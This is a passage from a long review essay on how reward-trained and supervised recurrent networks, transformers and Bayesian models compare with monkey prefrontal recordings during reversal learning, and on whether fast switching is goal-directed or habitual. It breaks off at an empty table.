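Wang and Kurth-Nelson compared their networks with results that other laboratories had published. Kim and colleagues made a more direct comparison between neurons recorded during reversals and networks doing a similar task. They used recordings by Bartolo and Averbeck from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys on the 70/30 task. Bartolo and Averbeck recorded between 573 and 1,023 neurons at once in each of the eight sessions.

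Kim and colleagues trained their 40 recurrent networks to copy the choices of a Bayesian model rather than to learn from rewards. Comparing these networks with the cortex can therefore help to answer whether a reward-trained network's resemblance to the cortex is evidence that rewards trained the cortex, though the study did not set out to test this.

### Copying an ideal observer

In supervised learning, a network receives the correct response and adjusts its weights to bring its own response closer. Kim and colleagues first let a network work through a block of trials. A Bayesian model that knew the reward probabilities then looked back over the whole block to work out when the reversal had happened. For each possible reversal trial r, it calculated

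P(outcomes | r) = ∏(k<r) q_k × ∏(k≥r) (1 − q_k)

Here q_k is 0.7 if the outcome on trial k favours the initially better option, either because that option was chosen and rewarded or because the other was chosen and not rewarded, and 0.3 otherwise. The most probable reversal point is the one consistent with the most outcomes.

The network then learned to switch four trials after the point where the model placed the reversal. If that was trial 12, for example, the correct answer was the first option up to trial 15 and the second from trial 16. Kim and colleagues added the delay because monkeys switch a few trials late, and a model that received the outcomes one at a time would too.

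The network received the outcome of each choice as an input, which it needed to switch at the right time. Outcomes also helped to set the correct answers, through the Bayesian model. But training did not favour a choice because it had brought a reward, whereas in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks it did. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the correct answers did not depend on what the network chose. Exactly one option would have been rewarded on every simulated trial, so a reward for one option gave the same evidence as no reward for the other. Kim and colleagues replied that the network has to sample the options to learn about the schedule. That is true of its inputs, but the reviewer was right about the correct answers. Kim and colleagues could have worked them out before the network made any choices, so trial and error had no part in setting them.

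The monkeys' task was more complicated than the networks'. *Reward-related choices determine information timing and flow across macaque lateral prefrontal cortex* describes the same design, in which every block began with two new pictures and the monkeys had to discover whether the reward depended on the picture or on the side where it appeared.

| | Monkeys | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 2, in eight sessions of 24 blocks | 40, with 20 blocks each |
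| Trials per block | 80 | 24 in training, 36 in the test |
| When the reversal came | Middle 20 trials | Middle 10 trials |
| Options | Two pictures, or two sides | A and B |
| What they learned from | Rewards | Correct answers |

After training, the networks stayed with one option despite occasional failures and then switched abruptly, much as the monkeys did. This agreement is expected, because Kim and colleagues had trained the networks to behave this way.

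The Bayesian model may also describe the monkeys poorly. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks to the choices of two monkeys in Bartolo and Averbeck's experiment. Networks with only one or two units predicted the choices better than an ideal Bayesian observer. In the monkey they describe in most detail, a failure weakened the preference for the chosen option but did not count as a success for the other one, which is closer to model-free learning than to inference.

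### Line attractors

Deco and Rolls's circuit has two separate stable states, one for each rule, and cannot add up evidence over several trials. A 70/30 schedule requires a memory that can hold intermediate values. A line attractor can hold them because it is a continuous row of stable states. Activity stays in place on the line until an input moves it along, and returns to the line if pushed off it.

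Two units are enough to make a line attractor. Suppose that at every step both units take on the average of their two activities. If both are at 0.6, or at any other shared level, they stay there. An input that raises both from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore has a lasting effect. If an input instead raises only the first unit, from 0.6 to 0.8, both units are at 0.7 one step later. Their average has persisted, but the difference between them has disappeared.

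Such a memory suits reversal learning. While a learner stays with the old option on the 70/30 schedule, each failure adds 0.85 to the natural log of the odds of a reversal, and each reward subtracts the same amount. A network can keep this running total by moving its activity along the line in equal steps.

To look for a running total in the cortex, Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's firing varied with the probability of a reversal, then used these measurements as weights to combine the firing of all the neurons into one number, x. Over the trials before a monkey switched, x rose. It peaked on the switch trial and then fell, so it is not a lasting record of which option is rewarded. A second number, weighted by how strongly each neuron's firing varied with the monkey's choice, moved gradually from one option to the other.

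Kim and colleagues then tested whether outcomes could explain the changes in x from trial to trial:

x_(k+1)(t) = x_k(t) + R_k(t)

Here k is the trial, t is a moment within the trial, and R_k(t) is the average change in x from trial k to the next. They calculated R separately for rewarded and unrewarded trials. Unrewarded trials usually raised x and rewarded trials usually lowered it, and the predictions followed the real activity closely at every moment of the trial. The networks gave the same result.

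The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kim and colleagues also calculated R separately for each trial's position relative to the switch. Even if outcomes had no effect on x, these averages would include its rise before the switch and its fall afterwards, so the equation would predict both. The different effects of rewards and failures are better evidence that x adds up outcomes. But outcomes no longer had these effects around the switch. The signal rose to its peak even if the previous trial had been rewarded, and it fell after the switch trial whatever the outcome.

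### Stable before the choice, moving during it

In a pure line attractor, x should stay still between one outcome and the next. The main finding is that in the monkeys it did so only at the start of each trial. While the monkey waited and then held its gaze on the dot, x hardly changed. When the pictures appeared and the monkey chose, x changed quickly, and it kept changing until the time of the reward.

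Kim and colleagues also measured whether the signal was stable, meaning that small deviations die out. They described the deviation z of x from its average over a short interval by

z(t+1) = a z(t)

Deviations shrink when a is below 1. The value of a was below 1 from 2.5 seconds to 1 second before the pictures appeared, close to 1 around the time the monkey fixed its gaze, and above 1 when the pictures appeared.

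A statistical model could predict the path of x up to the reward from its values in the first fifth of a second of fixation, when x was still steady. In 86% of the test cases, it did better than a model trained on starting values from randomly chosen trials.

The paths also stay apart. After a failure, x was higher throughout most of the next trial than in the trial before, and after a reward it was lower. Kim and colleagues call such paths separable. Separability matters because another brain area may need to use the signal while it is changing. If the paths for a 30% and a 60% chance of reversal crossed, x would have the same value for both at the crossing, and that area could not distinguish them from x alone. Kim and colleagues propose that the line attractor provides the starting point of each path, which lets the cortex track the evidence while it also controls a choice.

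The trained networks behaved similarly, but their reversal signal was steady before the choice only when Kim and colleagues had trained them to hold their output at zero during a waiting period. The signal changed more in networks without this requirement. The monkeys' signal may likewise be steady at least partly because they had to hold their gaze.

In the networks, the memory had to come from the learned connections. A trial lasted 500 milliseconds, but each unit's own activity faded with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so less than 1% of it would remain after 100 milliseconds without input.

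### Changing the signal in the networks

To test whether the reversal signal causes the switch or only accompanies it, Kim and colleagues gave the networks an extra 50-millisecond input just before a choice, either on the switch trial or on one of the two trials before it.

An input that lowered x delayed the switch, and stronger inputs delayed it more often. An input that raised x on the trials before the switch made it come earlier. Inputs in a random direction had much weaker effects. The timing of the switch therefore depended on this signal, or on something closely tied to it.

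Nobody did the same to the monkeys. Kim and colleagues instead looked at natural fluctuations in the recordings. On the trial before the switch, activity for the original choice tended to be lower when x was higher than usual for that trial. We would expect this if x drives the switch, but a third influence on both signals would produce the same correlation.

### The reviewers' objections

In its published review, the journal *eLife* judged Kim and colleagues' findings valuable but their evidence incomplete, because of how they trained the networks and analysed their dynamics.

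The Bayesian model used outcomes from the whole block, including those after the switch, which no animal could have known. One reviewer asked why Kim and colleagues had not simply trained the networks to solve the task and then looked at what emerged. They agreed that training without the Bayesian model would be more natural, and cited work by Schaeffer and colleagues, whose networks learned a related task directly and came to behave like an ideal Bayesian observer without copying one.

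The reviewer also objected that regression finds activity that varies with the probability of a reversal, but this may not be the activity that computes that probability. In a simulated network, researchers can work out the computation from the weights. The reviewer thought Kim and colleagues should have done so, but they left other methods to future work.

The reviewers also questioned lining up all the blocks at the trial where behaviour switched rather than the trial where the rewards did, because this alignment could itself produce a peak in x at the switch. Kim and colleagues replied that neural activity had predicted the switch trial in an earlier study. That is a reason to look at the switch trial, but it doesn't establish whether the peak would remain if they lined up the blocks at the reward reversal.

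The reviews changed the paper's main claim. The first version presented the moving signal as an alternative to a line attractor, and the revised version combines the two. Even so, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that activity is stable at the start of individual trials, not that these stable points form a line.

### Why a match does not identify the training

Kim and colleagues noticed that the main pattern across trials, a gradual shift in which one signal peaks while another moves steadily, resembles a published plot of activity in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's reward-trained network. They suggest that networks may develop it however they are trained. If so, finding the pattern in the cortex tells us little about how the cortex learned. By Bayes's rule,

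odds of reward training after a match = odds before × P(match | reward training) / P(match | other training)

If both kinds of training would probably produce the match, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely move.

The line attractor is even less specific, because it is compatible with gradual updating as well as with inference. Ji-An and colleagues found one in a simple model-free learner with a separate value for each option. When one option keeps failing, its value falls to zero while the other value does not change. Every level of the other value is therefore a resting point, and together these points form a line.

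Nobody showed the monkeys the correct choices, so they must have learned the task from its outcomes, but a reward prediction error need not have adjusted the synapses in their prefrontal cortex. Another brain area could learn from rewards and then supply the cortex with something like correct answers. The cortex could also learn to predict outcomes in general, whether or not they are rewarding. Or it could receive the reversal signal from another area, since *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* found that activity in the macaque hippocampus also tracks the probability of a reversal.

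These possibilities matter because the dispute with Rolls depends on whether a slow, model-free error signal trains the brain to reverse quickly. The recordings support the meta-reinforcement learning claim that activity carries evidence from trial to trial, but they do not show what trained that activity.

### Evidence that could identify the training

Networks that learn the same task by different methods sometimes differ internally. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained the same kind of recurrent network either on rewards or on correct answers (supervised training). The task presented two noisy streams of evidence and a cue indicating which one to use. Both methods could produce accurate networks. But while a stimulus stayed on, activity in the supervised networks nearly always settled into a constant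 pattern, whereas in the reward-trained networks it often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak. The groups of units that favoured each answer were about equal in size after reward training and usually unequal after supervised training.

The oscillations would be hard to use as evidence of how a brain learned, because they became much more common in reward-trained networks when the random starting weights covered a wider range, and nobody knows the corresponding starting point for a monkey's cortex.

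*Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* compares networks trained to move a simulated primate arm with recordings from monkey motor cortex. Kononov and colleagues made no such comparison with real neurons. Only the reward-trained networks matched the recordings, and the match depended on the simulated arm having realistic mechanics. Neural recordings can therefore provide evidence for one training method over another if the methods predict different activity. However, these recordings came from motor cortex, and the task involved no reversals.

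Such a comparison still seems to be missing for reversal. Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network by imitation and by reward on bandits, but compared only the scores. Ji-An and colleagues came closer with a two-step task in which the reward probabilities reversed. They fitted some networks to animals' choices, trained another to earn rewards, and examined how each outcome changed the next choice. The reward-trained network did not update its preferences as the animals did. Reward training therefore does not guarantee that a network will resemble animals, and a resemblance would not prove that it had been trained that way. A direct test would train identical networks on the 70/30 task by both methods and compare each with the monkeys' neurons, using a measure on which the two kinds of network differ.

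Recordings made during learning would probably be more informative than recordings from animals that already know the task. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020) trained many simulated networks with different learning rules and found that a classifier could tell which rule had produced which network, even for types of network it had not been trained on. When the measurements were noisy or covered only some of the units, activity measured repeatedly during learning was a more robust guide to the rule than connection strengths. Several hundred units might be enough. Kim and colleagues recorded that many, but their monkeys already knew the task. The rat recordings in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* show that researchers can follow prefrontal activity while an animal learns a rule.

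*Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* compared 48 networks with 48 rats from an old experiment by Brunswik, counting errors on each trial from the first block through a series of reversals. The rats adapted faster to the later reversals. As another check, researchers could put networks trained by imitation through the same sequence and see whether they improve at the same points as the rats.

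A brain–machine interface would allow a more exact test. An animal controls something like a cursor through its neural activity, and the experimenters decide how each neuron's firing moves it, so they can calculate how activity should change during learning. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) shows that the changes expected under supervised learning and reinforcement learning can differ in direction. In an ordinary reversal task, nobody knows how prefrontal firing produces the choice, so researchers would first have to estimate it.

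The most direct way to test Wang and Kurth-Nelson's prediction about dopamine in early training is to interfere with the supposed training signal, which Hattori and colleagues did not do in their experiments in mice. Researchers could disrupt brief dopamine signals to the prefrontal cortex during an animal's first reversals, restore them later and record whether the reversal signal had formed. They would need a control task with fixed rewards, because an animal that had merely lost interest in the reward would also fail to learn.

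## How close the learned rule comes to ideal inference, and where it fails

Kim and colleagues used a Bayesian model to set the correct answers for their networks, but training on rewards alone can also push a network towards ideal inference. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why.

### Why training on many tasks favours inference

Suppose that training includes 10,000 occasions on which the network has settled on the better of two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and that these probabilities have just swapped on 500 of those occasions. The chosen option then fails four times in a row on about 120 of the 500 occasions with a swap (500 × 0.7⁴) and on about 77 of the 9,500 without one (9,500 × 0.3⁴). The network has received the same inputs on all 197 occasions, so it has to respond to them in the same way. Staying would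 bring a reward on about 90 of them and switching on about 107, so training favours switching. After only three failures, staying would bring about 231 rewards and switching about 197, so training favours staying.

Swaps make up 61% of the 197 occasions, which is the probability that Bayes's rule gave the inferring learner in the opening section. Nobody has to program the rule, because random sampling of tasks produces the right proportions. Ortega and colleagues write this as

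P(x_t | history) = Σ P(θ | history) P(x_t | θ, history)

where x_t is the next outcome, θ stands for the hidden facts about the task, and the sum covers all their possible values. A network that does as well as possible on average must therefore act as if it weighted each possible task by its probability given the history.

The best action is the same after any two histories that lead to the same belief about the hidden facts. In a bandit with fixed reward probabilities, for example, a learner needs only the number of wins and losses on each arm, not their order. The best policy also takes into account the information each choice would provide.

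The argument assumes that the network can carry out the ideal policy and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. In the largest bandit problem of Duan and colleagues, training did not find the ideal policy.

### Acting well without a compact belief

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for them to calculate the ideal solution. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal.

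They then asked whether the networks' internal computations also resembled the ideal learner's. They trained one mapping to convert each network's activity into the ideal learner's memory, such as its counts of wins and losses, and another to convert in the opposite direction. If both conversions preserve the memory and the resulting behaviour, the two learners perform equivalent computations.

The first conversion worked well. The second often changed the behaviour, probably because the networks kept details that the ideal learner discards. For example, a win followed by a loss gives the same counts as a loss followed by a win, but the two sequences may leave a network in different states. Training does not penalise networks for keeping these extra details.

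Mikulik and colleagues could often recover the ideal memory from untrained networks too, because random recurrent connections tend to give each history its own pattern of activity. So finding a belief in neural activity is weak evidence that the brain computes it, at least when the decoding method is flexible enough. Kim and colleagues used a simple weighted sum of firing, so this concern applies less to their reversal signal. In Schwarcz (2026), *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, fully trained networks reached ideal inference about several interacting hidden variables. However, networks with random recurrent connections and a trained output did only as well as a learner that ignored the interactions, and sometimes became confident in a wrong answer.

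None of Mikulik's tasks included a hidden change like a reversal. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested prediction under such changes. Their networks received sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changed at unmarked points. The best networks came close to the ideal predictor, although they had to infer both when the probability had changed and what it had become.

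### Adding a prediction objective

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared networks with ideal beliefs on six kinds of task, several of which had a changing hidden state:

- **Bandit:** two arms with fixed, unknown reward probabilities.
- **Dynamic bandit:** each arm has a good and a bad state, with reward probabilities of 90% and 10% in the simplest version, and a 10% chance of switching state on each trial.
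- **Tiger:** one door hides a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that costs 100. For 1 point, the network can listen for a hint that is right 70% or 80% of the time.
- **Dynamic Tiger:** the tiger also has a 10% chance of changing doors at each step.
- **Oracle bandit:** a poorly paid eleventh arm reveals which of the other ten pays best, much as in the task of Wang and colleagues.
- **Hidden goal:** a cart moves along a track and has to find out from noisy rewards which of two positions is the goal.

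The dynamic bandit is the closest task to reversal learning, although its arms change independently. After a long run of rewards, an ideal observer's belief that an arm is in its good state levels off at 89%, and a single failure cuts it to 48%. The belief about an untried arm drifts towards 50%, so one failure can make an arm that hasn't been tried for a long time the better choice.

Kuo and colleagues trained one set of networks on rewards alone, as in RL². In the other set, they trained the recurrent part to predict the next observation and reward, and used reward errors only to train the small network that chose actions. This use of prediction came from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. In both sets, information passed from the recurrent units to the choice through a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units.

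Both kinds of network earned close to the maximum on most tasks. Kuo and colleagues then used the two-way test on the narrow layer. The table gives the average squared error of each conversion, in hundredths.

| Task | Ideal belief from activity, rewards only | Ideal belief from activity, with prediction | Activity from ideal belief, rewards only | Activity from ideal belief, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
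| Bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit (both arms alike) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic Tiger (80% hints) | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

In the dynamic bandit, the ideal belief was about as easy to recover from the reward-trained networks as from the other networks. Their activity encoded the belief, but not compactly, because it also varied in ways unrelated to the belief. In the oracle bandit, by contrast, the narrow layer represented the belief poorly.

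The behaviour also differed on the oracle bandit, where the reward-trained networks learned to try the informative arm first but did not use its clue consistently, while the networks with prediction found the best policy. Wang and colleagues' reward-trained network did solve a very similar task. Kuo and colleagues say that their own clue was less structured, although both clues were a single number. The network type may also have mattered, because Wang and colleagues used LSTM units and Kuo and colleagues used ordinary recurrent units. Only the networks with prediction came close to the best possible score on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% hints.

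Training with prediction did not make the activity of the recurrent units themselves compact. On the ordinary bandit, the error in deriving this activity from the ideal belief was 11.43 after training with rewards alone and 21.37 after training with prediction. If the prefrontal cortex corresponds to these units, neither kind of training gives us reason to expect a compact code for the belief there.

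The networks with prediction also weaken the challenge to Rolls. Their recurrent connections learned to predict what would happen next, and this is much closer to learning a model of the task than to strengthening rewarded actions. When Kuo and colleagues also trained those connections on reward errors, the match with ideal beliefs did not improve consistently. A brain that learned this way could still use dopamine, if dopamine carries the broader prediction errors that Costa and colleagues reported. But its fast reversals would not show that a purely model-free signal is enough to produce them.

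### When the task differs from training

A network can be ideal for its training tasks and perform badly on others. Suppose it trains on a 70/30 schedule in which the options have a 25% chance of swapping after every trial. The ideal policy is to stay after every reward and switch after every failure. If the network is then given a 70/30 task that never reverses, it will leave the better option after every failure. It will choose the better option on 70% of trials and collect a reward on 58%, whereas a learner that stayed with the better option would collect one on 70%.

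The network would have earned a reward on only 54% of training trials, so its score would rise on the stable task, and that rise could hide the mistake. More varied training can prevent the problem, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson's volatility network showed.

A third option creates a worse problem. Suppose that in training the reward always switched between A and B and never came from C, and that now only C is rewarded. The network switches to B when A fails and returns to A when B fails. An ideal learner for the training tasks would also alternate forever, because it assigns zero probability to C being rewarded, and Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero. The network might choose C by chance, but its training would not have prepared it for a reward there. Deco and Rolls's circuit has the same limitation. An animal whose synapses still change could slowly learn about C.

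*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general weakness of such agents, which act in new situations as if their uncertainty were well calibrated. Genewein and colleagues found an example in an LSTM network trained on 256-step sequences, half of which changed at step 128. On a 512-step test sequence with no changes, its predictions fell furthest short of the ideal predictor's around step 128, where it predicted a change that did not occur, and around step 384.

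Kuo and colleagues trained networks on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% hints, then tested them on 80% hints without further training. Although better hints make the task easier, the reward-trained networks scored −25.56 points on average. The networks with prediction scored −15.94, which was close to the best possible.

The scores discount later points by 5% per step, and episodes on this task lasted 30 to 40 steps. A network that listened at every step would therefore score between −15.7 and −17.4. The reward-trained networks did worse, so they must have lost points by opening doors. The better score is less impressive than it looks, because a network could match it without ever finding the treasure.

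Another of their tests resembles the problem of the third option. The networks first trained on oracle bandits in which the best arm was always one of arms 1 to 5, then moved to bandits in which it was always one of arms 6 to 10. Both kinds of network trained further on the new bandits, and those with prediction adapted faster. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that performance on unfamiliar tasks also improves with larger models, longer training and more varied experience.

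### Fast adaptation without recurrence

Recurrence is one way to make past outcomes available to the next choice. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, does this without feeding its activity back into itself. It keeps a separate record of each past item and combines these records when it needs them:

output = Σ w_i v_i, with w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j)

Here q is a list of numbers that the network computes from the current situation, k_i is a similar list that labels past item i, and v_i is the content stored with that item. The more closely k_i matches q, the more v_i contributes. Most transformers also rescale q · k_i. A recurrent network must fit its whole past into a fixed number of units, while a transformer's memory grows with each item.

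Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on simulated mazes in *From Memories to Maps*. In each new maze, the locations had unfamiliar sensory codes, and the model received a record of another agent's exploration. With its weights fixed, it scored near the maximum in grid-shaped mazes once the record included a single reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the model found a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, versus 2% for random choices.

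Fang and Rajan found that their model stored partly finished calculations along with its memories and used them when it had to choose. This differs from standard model-free and model-based methods. They trained the model on correct actions, and it did not have to decide where to explore, so their experiment does not show that rewards alone can produce this ability.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a transformer on rewards. It chose among three arms whose reward probabilities stayed the same for a block of random length. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best arm scores 1, it reached 0.70 when blocks lasted 30 episodes on average, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When the arms changed after every episode, its score fell to 0.04, no better than chance, because past rewards no longer helped.

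The transformer's performance also depended on the length of its record of the past. It scored 0.70 with room for 1,024 items (each a piece of an action, observation or reward), but did no better than random choice with room for only 32. Genewein and colleagues found that their transformers came close to ideal prediction on sequences as long as those used in training, but predicted less accurately than LSTM networks on much longer ones.

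The recurrent prefrontal network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson assume is one of several possible bases for fast learning. Fang and Rajan compare their model's memory to the hippocampus, which stores individual experiences. Such a memory could supply the lasting record that Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network lacked in Harlow's task.

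## Whether the fast switch is goal-directed or an elaborate habit

Switching quickly is not enough for a network to show the kind of behaviour that Rolls connects with emotion, because he also requires the current value of the goal to control that behaviour. The definition in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) does not include this condition. Rolls added it in 2025 to exclude well-worn habits, in which the stimulus triggers the response directly. These habits usually come with few signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate, even when they serve to avoid something unpleasant.

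### The devaluation test

Rolls relies on devaluation to tell goal-directed actions from habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual experiment. Rodents learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make that food unattractive to half the animals, away from the lever, by letting them eat their fill of it or pairing it with something aversive. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. Finally, all the animals can press the lever again, but pressing it no longer brings food.

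Withholding the food matters because an animal that tasted it could learn to stop pressing because the food was disappointing. An animal that presses less from the start must combine two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that the food is no longer worth having.

The effect of devaluation depends on the amount of training. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* shows data from animals that had earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the test. Devaluation clearly reduced pressing after 120 rewards but had much less effect after 360.

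Rolls applies the same test to neurons. When an animal has eaten its fill of a food, cells in the orbitofrontal cortex stop responding to it, while cells in earlier sensory areas respond much as before. The animal usually still wants other foods, so the change is specific to one reward.

### Dopamine, the striatum and habit

Rolls's link between dopamine and habit follows from how habits form. An animal tries various responses to a stimulus, and a reward strengthens the connection between the stimulus and the preceding response. A reward prediction error is a suitable signal for this strengthening. The connection does not encode which reward followed, so a later change in that reward's value cannot affect it.

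Experiments on the brain broadly agree. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), disrupting the dopamine supply to the striatum tends to leave animals goal-directed, while disrupting the prefrontal cortex tends to make them act from habit. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) cites experiments in which animals stayed sensitive to devaluation after researchers disrupted the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum. The anatomical match is imperfect, because Rolls's diagram of the pathways emphasises the ventral (lower) striatum. The experiments also don't establish whether dopamine helps to train the prefrontal cortex, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson propose.

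### Which option pays and what the payment is worth

Reversal and devaluation change different parts of an option's value:

value of an option = probability that it brings the reward × worth of the reward

Suppose the left lever brings juice 90% of the time and the right lever 10%, and juice is worth 1. The levers are then worth 0.9 and 0.1. A reversal swaps the probabilities, so the animal should change levers. If the animal has drunk its fill, juice and both levers are worth 0, so it should stop pressing.

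The ability to reverse and the ability to adjust to devaluation can occur separately. The monkeys with selective orbitofrontal lesions, described earlier, reversed normally but had trouble adjusting to a devalued food. The successor representation, which Okitsu and Sakai (2026) discuss in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, can show the opposite pattern. It stores which situations tend to follow one another separately from what each is worth, so it can respond to devaluation immediately. But if it learns those links gradually, it will be slow to adjust when the levers swap.

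This weakens Rolls's inference from one-trial reversal to the conclusion that the emotional system of primates uses a model. One-trial reversal is good evidence for a model of which stimulus is currently rewarded, but it does not show that the monkey's licking depends on how much it wants the juice. The monkeys had practised at length, which is when habits usually form. In Rolls's favour, *Predictive representations* lists complex tasks among the conditions that keep behaviour goal-directed, and a task with frequent reversals may be complex enough.

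Deco and Rolls's circuit has the same gap. The rule and the shape together determine whether the model licks, so satiety would not affect licking unless someone added an input for hunger.

### The two-step task

The best evidence that a reward-trained network does more than form simple habits comes from the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 to separate planning from model-free learning. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's version, as in the rat experiment by Miller and colleagues, each of the two choices leads to its usual place 80% of the time and to the other choice's usual place 20% of the time. One place gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and these probabilities have a 2.5% chance of switching on each trial. When a choice leads to the less likely place and a reward follows, a planner switches to the other choice on the next trial, as the rats did, whereas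 a model-free learner tends to repeat the choice that preceded the reward.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, froze its weights, and tested it on 300 more episodes. The network chose as a planning algorithm would. They then compared its prediction errors with those of a planning algorithm and a model-free algorithm.

The planner in this comparison infers which place is currently more likely to give reward. If it is 90% sure that this is the first place, it values the two places at 0.82 and 0.18. The choice that usually leads to the first place is then worth 0.69. If that choice leads to the second place instead, the prediction error on arrival is 0.18 − 0.69 = −0.51, ignoring discounting.

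The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). Because the planner's errors overlap with those of the model-free algorithm, Wang and Kurth-Nelson isolated the part of the model-free errors that the planner's errors did not account for. That part accounted for almost none of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.00000058). The comparison used one of the eight trained networks.

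These figures show that the network's expectations follow the hidden state of the task, but they don't show how it chooses. A learner could infer which place is rewarded and then repeat the choice that had worked best in that situation before, without considering where the choice leads. After enough training, its expectations and prediction errors would be much the same as the planner's.

### Fixed responses that look like planning

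Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated two learners of this kind. They used a simplified two-step task in which the better place gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. The first learner, "reward-as-cue", has a fixed response to each combination of the last place and the last outcome. For instance, after a reward in place a, it makes the choice that usually leads to a. The second, "latent-state", uses Bayes's rule to infer which place is currently better and has a fixed response to each conclusion.

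| Learner | Basis of the choice | After a reward in the unusual place | Past trials that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, model-free | Learned value of each first choice | Tends to repeat the choice | Several |
| Planner | Where each choice leads, and what that place is worth | Tends to switch | Several |
| Reward-as-cue | Fixed response to the last place and outcome | Tends to switch | One |
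| Latent-state | Fixed response to the inferred state | Tends to switch | Several |

The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the gradual learner on 59.4%. The latent-state learner was rewarded about as often as the planner. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the planner from the latent-state learner by fitting models to 100,000 simulated trials, but they expect this to be harder with real animals, which do fewer trials and may mix strategies.

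Akam and colleagues think a subject would need long experience to acquire such responses, because the link between the place of the last reward and the best next choice only becomes apparent over many reversals. They doubt that such responses explain most human results, since people typically do about 200 trials after the experimenters have explained the task. The explanation is much more plausible for the network, which had a million training trials with about 25,000 switches.

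Wang and Kurth-Nelson examined the influence of several past trials and report that the pattern rules out one model-free alternative. This kind of analysis can exclude the reward-as-cue learner but not the latent-state learner.

Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing where the first choices lead, so that the place of the last reward no longer indicates which choice to make. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment with this design. The reversals make fixed responses harder to learn, but a recurrent network with enough training could still learn one for each combination of where the choices lead and which place is rewarded. A stricter test would freeze the network's weights before reversing the destinations for the first time.

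Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, built a network that behaves like a planner without planning. A recurrent part, representing the prefrontal cortex, learned to predict the next observation. A non-recurrent part, representing the basal ganglia, used reward prediction errors to learn which action to take. With its weights frozen, the network switched its choice after rewards in the unusual place, as a planner would. But it predicted what would follow an action only after choosing that action, and it used the prediction only for training, so it did not choose actions by predicting their results.

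Results from mice fit this model. When Blanco-Pozo and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons just after a mouse's first choice, the mouse became more likely to repeat it. Stimulating or inhibiting the neurons at the outcome had no detectable effect on the next choice, although rewards themselves had a strong effect. In the model, a dopamine signal at the outcome strengthens the action the mouse has just taken, poking the reward port, rather than the earlier choice between left and right.

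This account partly preserves Rolls's division of labour, because dopamine trains responses in the basal ganglia and does not carry the fast effect of rewards. But those responses depend on an inferred state, so they can change after one informative outcome. A habit in this sense can be far more flexible than the stimulus–response habits Rolls describes. Akam and colleagues regard the inferred state as a simple model of the world, and the difference between model-based and model-free learning as one of degree.

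### Devaluing a reward in the trained network

Devaluation would test the network in a way the two-step task does not. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report no such test, but the network's design allows a prediction. Once its weights are frozen, its choices can change only through its inputs and activity, and its reward input is a number that does not identify the reward.

Suppose a network has learned to press whichever of two levers currently brings juice. The better lever brings juice on 90% of presses. Each press carries an effort penalty of 0.1, and the network can also wait without penalty. While juice is worth 1, pressing the better lever gives an average net reward of 0.8. When juice is worth nothing, pressing gives −0.1, so the network should wait.

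If juice was always worth 1 in training and no input signals satiety, the network will press because nothing it receives has changed. When no juice comes during the test, it will try the other lever as it would after a reversal, regardless of what juice is worth.

Adding an input for satiety after training would not help. An input that never varied in training works like a constant, so training would not have tuned its weights to be useful when it changes. The network might press or wait, but not because the juice had lost its value.

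Now suppose juice is worth nothing in half of the training episodes because the agent is sated. Always pressing the better lever earns an average of 0.35 per trial, while pressing it only when juice has value earns 0.40. Training therefore favours waiting when sated, if the network can detect satiety.

| Worth of juice in training | Signal of satiety | First choice when sated |
|---|---|---|
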